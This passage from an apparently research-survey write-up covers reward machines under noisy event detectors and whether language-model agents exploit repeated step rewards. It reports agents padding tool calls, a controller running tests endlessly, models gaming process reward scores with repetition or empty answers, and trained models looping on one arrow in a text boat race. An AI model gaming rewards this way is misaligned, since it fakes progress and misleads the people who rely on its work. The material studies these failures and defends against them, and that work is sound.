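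Their method therefore keeps a belief, which is a probability for each machine state, and updates it after every reading. After the coffee sensor fires, the belief is about 0.65 on "has coffee" and 0.35 on "no coffee yet". The agent sees the belief, and its reward on each step is the rise in the probability of success minus the rise in the probability of failure. The method adds potential-based shaping, with the potential averaged over the belief.

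The belief update treats every reading as new evidence, even when the agent hasn't moved. In one of Parac and colleagues' examples, the agent walks into a wall next to the coffee machine and gets the same reading three times, and the belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 to 0.96. If a poster had caused the first reading, the system would have become nearly certain that the agent had coffee while the agent stood in front of the poster. Parac and colleagues report that this flaw had little practical effect in their experiments. An existing remedy is a neural network that learns how readings depend on each other over time, but it needs perfect labels during training.

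### Learning the machine from doubtful events

Parac and colleagues also learn the machine instead of writing it by hand. They record the events the sensors reported in each run, with probabilities, and sample ten definite versions of the run from those probabilities. A logic-based learning program then looks for a machine that correctly sorts the runs into successes, failures and unfinished attempts. Each run has a weight, which is the penalty for leaving it unexplained, and the program can accept that penalty if doing so makes the machine simple enough. This keeps it from adding machine states just to account for sensor errors. When the current machine predicts the outcomes of runs too poorly, the program learns a new one.

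All of this relies on one error-free signal, which shows whether a run has succeeded, failed or not ended. Parac and colleagues suggest that a human supervisor could provide it. Without it, the program would have nothing reliable to check the doubtful events against.

The tests covered three tasks in the office grid and three in the water world, with sensor reports that were right 100, 90 or 80 percent of the time. The sensors are more accurate than these figures suggest. On the 108-cell map, a sensor must be accurate on 99.5 percent of its readings for its coffee reports to be right 80 percent of the time. In the main tests, only the sensor for the first event in the task was noisy.

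The agent with the learned machine did about as well as one with a correct hand-written machine, though it took longer to train. It did worse at visiting four places in order with 80 percent reports, where one difficult set of maps pulled the average down. An older method that assumes perfect labels learned the office tasks when it had them, but did much worse with imperfect labels. An agent with a recurrent network and no machine failed on all three office tasks at every noise level.

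When each report was right 80 percent of the time, the method learned sequences of up to three places, began to do worse at four and failed at five. Five such reports are all correct only about a third of the time, so the program has few correctly reported successes to learn from.

When all the sensors for the coffee task were noisy, the learned machine did better than the correct one. On every step there was a small chance that the sensors had mistakenly reported coffee and then the office, so the correct machine's belief that the task was finished gradually rose until it passed one half and ended the episode. If 0.2 percent of the remaining belief shifted to "finished" on each step, this would take about 350 steps, and episodes could last 500. In the learned machine, this belief happened to rise more slowly. A hand-written machine can therefore describe the task correctly and still work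 poorly with noisy sensors.

The weights also remove the method's guarantee. With perfect labels, the older method provably settles on a correct machine, but Parac and colleagues construct a case where their method alternates between two wrong machines forever. The switches become very rare over time, because learning the hundredth machine takes about 500 million new runs.

### Reading events from images

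In most of these experiments, someone still had to build the detectors. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanyer and colleagues had a language model write the labelling function as code, but such code needs access to the environment's internal state, which a robot with a camera doesn't have. In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) detect events from images. A language model first turns the task descriptions into a list of events and a reward machine for each task. A vision-language model then looks at recorded images and answers one question at a time, such as whether the drawer is open.

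The machine records what has already happened, so each question concerns only what the current image shows. In tests, asking the model to judge progress on the whole task worked much worse. On a grid task where the agent had to reach three triangles in order of colour, the agent with a machine succeeded every time, while an agent rewarded by the model's estimate of overall progress succeeded 31 percent of the time. Across all twelve tasks, set in a grid, a simulated robot scene and a 3D room, the agent with a machine had success rates from 53 to 100 percent and beat every agent without one.

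The model's accuracy varied widely. In the grid it was right 99.6 percent of the time. In the robot scene it recognised an unlocked drawer 98 percent of the time but was right about whether the window was fully open only 59 percent of the time. Always answering "no" to the window question would have been right more often, because the window was open in only 36 percent of the images.

Parac and Ardon use two kinds of background knowledge to make the system's belief less sensitive to such errors. First, the machine includes physical preconditions, so a report that the drawer is open can't count while the drawer is locked. Second, they give the system the combinations of events that can occur together. In the grid, for example, every object has a colour and a shape. If the detector reports "red" with no shape, the system gives a 94 percent probability that the object has not been reached. If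 it reports "red" and "circle", the probability that the object has been reached rises to 84 percent.

To measure what errors do, they took a grid task with six objects, where red ones must come before blue and blue before green, and flipped correct labels at random:

| Share of labels flipped | Episodes in which the machine state went wrong | Success when trusting each label | Success with the belief |
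|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.5% | 15% | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 2% | 46% | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 75% | 0.16 | 0.52 |

An error rate that looks negligible for a single image spoils many episodes, because an error can occur at every step. The background knowledge matters too. A belief update without it, like the one Parac and colleagues use, succeeded 74 percent of the time when 0.5 percent of labels were flipped and never when 2 percent were. Updating the full belief also requires a rough estimate of the detector's error rate, which Parac and Ardon get from correctly labelled runs. Assuming half the true error rate did no harm. Assuming double the true rate lowered success by 2 points when 2 percent of labels were flipped, and to zero when 5 percent were.

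In the robot scene, the belief raised success at opening both the drawer and the window from 59 to 98 percent, the same as with perfect labels. The simpler trackers also ran on machines without the states for "unlocked", so the gain isn't due to the belief alone. Success at closing and relocking them reached 53 percent, against 97 percent with perfect labels. A different learning algorithm reached 92 percent with the same faulty labels, so the labels caused only part of the shortfall.

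These results provide little evidence about agents that seek out the detector's mistakes. Most of the agents learned from a fixed set of recorded runs, so they couldn't search for new views that fooled the model. The agents that did explore were in the grid, where a small network trained on the model's answers made almost no errors. The reward formula could also be exploitable. It gives the change in how much the agent has probably earned so far, with no discount factor. An agent that could make an image look like progress and then like no progress would therefore gain a small net reward each time, as it would by picking up and dropping the box.

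### Doing without a separate detector

If the state contains the facts that matter, the machine can read them directly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, each transition has a formula about the state, such as x ≥ 2 and x < 3, in place of an event. In the corridor, "the position is at least 4 and less than 5" would replace the detector for B. This removes one source of error when the state is a list of reliable numbers, but it doesn't help with a camera image, where no single number shows whether a drawer is open.

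The paper's second algorithm also learns the machine. It starts with a one-state machine and compares the rewards the machine predicts with those the environment gives. When they differ, the algorithm stores the run, and a solver searches for the machine with the fewest states that reproduces every reward in the stored runs. The designer supplies only a template, such as an interval for each number in the state, and the solver fills in the limits. The paper reports that its methods matched existing reward-machine methods and beat ordinary reinforcement learning.

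In the limit, the learned machine is "almost surely equivalent" to the true one, meaning that it gives the same rewards on every possible run. The proof assumes that every sequence of states occurs infinitely often and that the available formulas can express the true machine. In the corridor, once A is done, "the position is at least 4" rewards B on the same runs as "the position is 4", so the solver could return either. If someone later added a door into cell 6, only the first formula would reward B there.

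The algorithm also assumes that the environment's rewards are correct. Someone must already be computing them, and if that computation uses a faulty detector, the solver has to reproduce the detector's mistakes exactly. Unlike Parac and colleagues' program, the solver cannot leave a run unexplained.

### Inferring the machine from behaviour

Sometimes the rewards can't be observed, but an expert already knows how to do the task. An earlier method starts from the expert's policy and known event labels. It finds a set of machine states and transitions that could explain the policy, then works out rewards that would make the policy optimal. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) describes a method that infers both the machine and the events that drive it, without being given the labels.

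The main clue is that the expert acts differently in the same place. In cell 3 of the key-and-door corridor, the expert moves right until it has the key and left afterwards. The current cell can't explain the difference, so the histories "2, 3" and "2, 3, 4, 3" must lead to different machine states. The method collects all such pairs and gives them to a solver, which looks for transitions and a labelling function that send the two histories in each pair to different states.

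An expert that always moves right in the three-checkpoint corridor gives no such clue. Shehab and colleagues assume an expert that values some randomness as well as reward, so its probability of each action depends on the reward ahead. In cell 0, this expert would be more likely to step right before it has collected the reward at A than after. Its exact action probabilities would therefore show that it keeps a record, but a few recorded runs give only rough estimates of them.

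The method also assumes that the user knows how the environment responds to each action and can put an upper limit on the number of machine states. Under these assumptions, Shehab and colleagues prove that a machine that fits all histories up to a certain length also fits every longer one. That length is the number of environment states times the square of the limit on machine states, which comes to 128 steps for the corridor's eight cells and at most four machine states. There are far too many histories of that length to collect, so they extend the method so that it queries only selected ones, and demonstrate it on several grid worlds.

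An expert's behaviour can identify a machine only up to policy equivalence, which means that the best policy under the learned machine acts like the expert after every history, though the rewards may differ. For example, potential-based shaping changes the rewards without changing the best policy, so observing the expert can't show whether it was trained with shaping. This is harmless if the aim is to copy the expert in the same environment, but it matters more if someone wants to use the machine to explain the expert's goals.

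### The right events in the wrong machine

A machine can also fit every run it was learned from and still leave out a step that people care about. Parac and colleagues describe an office that the agent can enter only after passing the coffee machine. Every successful run includes the coffee, so a learner that prefers small machines drops that step and rewards only reaching the office. In the three-checkpoint corridor, the same preference would produce a machine that rewards only reaching C. This causes no problem until a new route lets the agent skip the missing steps.

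Machines written from a description can have the wrong structure too. Parac and Ardon compared the language model's machines with ones that experts had written, by checking whether both accepted the same shortest sequences of events, up to 15 events long. When the model chose its own events and wrote a separate machine for each independent part of the task, 114 of 120 attempts matched. When it had to write one machine for the whole task, using the experts' events, it failed all ten attempts on each of three robot tasks whose steps can be done in several orders. The twelve policies above were trained with the experts' machines, so their success rates don't reflect this kind of error.

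A machine that matches an expert's can also reward the wrong behavior if the expert misread the task. Suppose someone asks an agent to open both the drawer and the window, and wants both left open. A machine that ticks off each event once would give full reward to an agent that opened the drawer, shut it again and then opened the window, even with a perfect detector. A designer could catch the mistake by writing out a few such runs and asking the person who gave the instruction which of them should count.

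## Do language-model agents exploit repeated credit?

A language model becomes an agent when a program lets it take actions, such as searching the web or editing a file, and feeds the results back to it. Many agent tasks take dozens of steps, so rewarding only the final answer gives the agent little to learn from. Developers therefore add rewards for each tool call, each smaller check its work passes, or each reasoning step that a second model approves. If training adds up these rewards, the agent can raise its total by taking steps that bring it no closer to the answer.

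Small language models have learned to exploit repeated credit in a toy environment, and others trained on summed step scores stopped solving the problems they were given. There is much less evidence about agents doing realistic work. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) documents cheating by current models, but mostly of other kinds, such as hard-coding the answers to tests or searching for the answer key.

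### Rewards for tool calls

Suppose a coding agent has 30 turns to fix a bug. Each tool call earns 0.1, and submitting a working fix earns 1 and ends the episode. There is no discounting.

| What the agent does | From tool calls | From the fix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes three useful calls, then submits a working fix | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Runs the same test on all 30 turns | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
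| Makes 29 calls, most of them useless, then submits a working fix | 2.9 | 1 | 3.9 |

The agent does best by stalling until its last turn, as the corridor agent did with a finishing bonus and no discounting.

*Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) caps the reward for tool calls to stop the model from repeating meaningless ones. An attempt earns 1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails, plus a bonus of 0.1 for each turn with a valid tool call, with the bonus capped at 1. Leaving aside a small reward for correct formatting, a failed attempt earns at most 0 and a successful one at least 1. But a success with three calls earns 1.3 and a success with ten earns 2, so the model still has a reason to add seven useless calls.

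Other designs limit how many times they reward each kind of call. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025), which trains models to work on images with tools, sets aside 1/N for each of the N tools a task requires, so calling one of them again can't raise the total for required tools above 1. It also gives a bonus for matching the required sequence of calls exactly, which an agent would lose by adding a call. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) gives its intermediate rewards, including 0.2 for a correct tool call, only on the first turn.

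Closing one loophole may leave others open, as in a student project at Stanford that trained a tiny controller to decide when a fixed code-writing model should edit, test or stop. One version of the reward had eight extra terms meant to encourage good habits, such as 0.02 for running the tests after an edit. In all five training runs with this version, the controller ended up solving none of the 29 held-out problems, while controllers rewarded only for a working program typically solved about 74 percent. Late in training, the controller with the extra terms spent 31 percent of its steps running tests and seldom chose to stop.

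The students had already restricted the testing reward to the first run after each edit, but every new edit makes that reward available again, just as returning to cell 0 did by resetting the corridor counter. The controller had fewer than 7,000 parameters, so the result is weak evidence of how a large model would behave under the same reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that each added shaping term gives the model something new to exploit.

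### Scores for reasoning steps

Developers can also reward the steps of a written solution. A process reward model is a second model that scores each step, usually for correctness. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) warned that if training sums these scores, the model being trained can get a very high return by repeating unnecessary steps. A restatement of the problem is correct, so it may score as well as a step that makes progress.

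The table shows three solutions with made-up scores. The last column adds 1 for a correct final answer.

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Weakest step | Weakest step, plus 1 if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem in three steps | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Does the same and adds four restatements | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, then 0.9 four times | 6.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Restates the problem three times and stops | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

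The sum rewards padding and even ranks the third solution, which has no answer, above the first. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, propose scoring a solution by its weakest step instead. Under their rule, every step up to and including the weakest has a return equal to the weakest score, and later steps have a return of zero. They implement this by weighting the scores so that the lowest dominates, then adding them up as usual, so the rest of the training code stays the same.

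They tested the idea on mathematics problems with three versions of the open model Qwen2.5. Their process reward model was trained on a dataset in which people marked individual steps as right or wrong. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and the model's average over five benchmarks fell from 39.5 percent before training to about 30 percent by step 80. With weakest-step scoring, the same model reached 49.3 percent, against 48.3 for one rewarded only for correct final answers. It also matched that model's accuracy on one benchmark in about 30 percent as many training steps. These figures come from the best saved version of each model, so they leave out anything that went wrong later in training.

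In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a solution opens with three thinking steps that score well and continues with six solution steps, some of them wrong. Summing the scores made the thinking more likely and the wrong steps less likely, so the model collapsed into thinking without ever solving anything, rather than into simple repetition. The corridor agent that collects the rewards at A and B but avoids C has a similar incentive.

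Weakest-step scoring removes the reward for padding, but it favors very short answers, because another step can only lower the score or leave it unchanged (see the third row of the table). In every run that relied on the step scores alone, the model eventually exploited them. In the main experiment, accuracy dropped sharply at training step 270 while the step scores rose, because the model was writing "Thank you." or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the scoring model, which reads from left to right and so can't detect that nothing follows the step it is scoring.

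The remedy was to check some final answers. When a tenth of the problems had known answers, training stayed stable and the average rose to 53.3 percent. The summed version collapsed at step 25 with or without known answers.

Repetition also came back in a run that combined weakest-step scoring with checked answers but doubled the weight of the step scores. Long, repetitive solutions began to reach correct answers, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving those solutions a reward of 0 didn't help much, because the model began repeating itself in ways the repetition detector missed. The weakest-step rule neither rewarded nor penalized the padding.

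The 2024 paper had proposed two other fixes. Clip caps the scores so that most steps earn 0 and only poor ones earn a negative reward. Delta rewards the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps. When these differences are added, the middle terms cancel, as in potential-based shaping, so extra steps can't make the total grow without limit. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes both fixes as preventing repetition, but the 2024 paper claims only that they alleviate the problem.

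### The boat race in text

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* tests repeated credit more directly. It turns the grid environments of Leike and colleagues, including the boat race, into text for a language model. The prompt shows the model the grid, its own symbol, the four possible moves, and its last few observations and moves, but doesn't mention the goal or the rewards.

Episodes last 50 steps instead of the original 100. Sailing round the ring and stepping on and off one arrow both earn a visible reward of 25 × 3 − 50 = 25, but the hidden score is 50 for the first and 0 for the second. The study lists the highest possible reward as about 50, which fits the original 100-step episodes. Four models played 100 episodes each without training on the task. The researchers then trained smaller models on the visible reward.

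| Model | Average reward | Average hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −19.0 | −14.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| The same model, told to complete laps | 6.8 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, after training | about 22 | about 0 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking sailed laps almost perfectly. In one episode, GPT-5-mini fell into a two-cell loop after step 36 and continued even after writing in its reasoning that it was going back and forth. Its average hidden score still corresponds to about one and a half laps, so it made some progress before or between such loops.

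The study counts this as reward hacking that occurs before any training. That seems too strong for the boat race, because the prompt never told the models that arrows earn reward. GPT-5-mini may just have navigated badly. The two models with negative scores weren't exploiting anything, since they earned little reward and made little progress.

Language models also repeat themselves when repetition earns no reward, so a loop is evidence that an agent is exploiting repeated credit only if the reward function credits the repeated step. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on simple games and found that varied reasoning often collapsed into fixed phrases, a failure they call the Echo Trap. It occurred even in a single-turn game, where no earlier step could be rewarded again. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that web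 agents frequently get stuck in unproductive loops and attributes this to poor planning.

The training results are better evidence. The researchers trained four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, a model makes several attempts from the same starting point, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Before training, all four models did badly on both measures. After it, they had learned to step on and off a single arrow. The two larger models earned about 22 of a possible 25 and made almost no net progress round the ring, although the 14-billion run stopped before it had fully converged.

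The study then looked for a training method that would break such habits:

- Larger models didn't help, as the boat race results show.
- A bonus for varied output made no difference when it was small, and a larger one made the models incoherent.
- Finer credit, which compares individual moves made from the same state, changed nothing in the two other environments where the researchers tried it.
- A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the exploit. The researchers tested this in a grid with a shortcut that is penalised only when a supervisor is watching.
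- Letting the model see its last ten moves instead of two didn't help in that grid either.

The researchers conclude that the models settle on the first rewarding behaviour without exploring enough to find the intended one. That may be true of the shortcut, but it can't fully explain the boat race. Even if a model sailed a lap, it would earn no more than it does from the loop, so GRPO wouldn't favour the lap. The text version in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* does state the reward rule in its prompt, and both behaviours earn the same there too, 10 over 20 steps.

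None of the remedies changed the reward. Rewarding each arrow only when it is next due would break the tie here and in the original boat race, but nobody seems to have tried this with a language model.

### Milestones for realistic tasks

Several recent methods for training language-model agents reward milestones, and some include the safeguards described in earlier sections. *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration with Constrained Data Synthesis* (2026) gives a tool call credit for orchestration only if every call it depends on has already run. An agent that tries to book a flight before searching for one would earn no orchestration credit for the booking. This resembles the next-due rule, except that steps that don't depend on each other can come in any order. A separate part of the reward covers whether individual calls are valid, so a call made out of order may still earn some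 reward.

*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) uses a detector that returns 1 when a step completes a subgoal, such as picking up an object in a simulated household. The detector's output depends only on that step, so if the agent picks up a mug, puts it down and picks it up again, it returns 1 both times. The training method therefore needs a separate record to count the milestone once. The same question about repeated credit arises for *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026), which marks the steps where an agent operating a phone app reaches a milestone.

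*MileGPO* (2026) identifies milestones by comparing successful and failed attempts. Because not every state in a successful attempt marks progress, it adjusts each state's credit according to how few steps separate it from a successful ending. It attributes its gains to this adjustment, not to giving milestone credit freely. *HIPIF* (2026) instead penalises an agent that repeats an action and gets the same result while working on the same subgoal. A model might avoid this penalty by varying the action slightly, much as Cheng and colleagues' model evaded their repetition detector.

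A third group of methods rewards changes in progress, so an agent that loses progress also loses the reward it earned for it. *Look Back to Reason Forward* (2025) trains an agent that keeps notes on a long document, and rewards the change in how much relevant information the notes contain. As long as losses count in full, deleting a fact and writing it down again earns no net reward.

*Tev* (2026) does the same with a measure of task progress that equals 1 exactly when the final check passes. It criticises rewards based on the share of tests passed, partly because they don't register when the agent undoes earlier work. Unlike potential-based shaping, it deliberately lets the agent keep the reward for partial progress at the end. Any successful attempt still outscores any failed one, but an agent might prefer a safe partial result to a risky attempt at full success. Suppose the agent has reached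 0.6 and could try a rewrite that succeeds 30 percent of the time and otherwise leaves it at 0.3. The rewrite is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51 on average, so the agent does better to stop. If only success were rewarded, the agent would do better to try the rewrite.

*HarnessMDP* (2026) trains a controller for the software around a language model. Its theory sets the potential to zero at the end of the episode, so the agent has to give back any reward for partial progress. But its experiments set every potential to zero, so they don't show whether shaping would help.

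The clearest measurement of these safeguards in this field is still Chen and colleagues' experiment with a vision-language model. In that experiment, rewarding changes in progress and enforcing the order of subgoals each made only a small difference. It covered one model on one family of tasks, so it is unclear how much a realistic agent gains from one-time or ordered credit.
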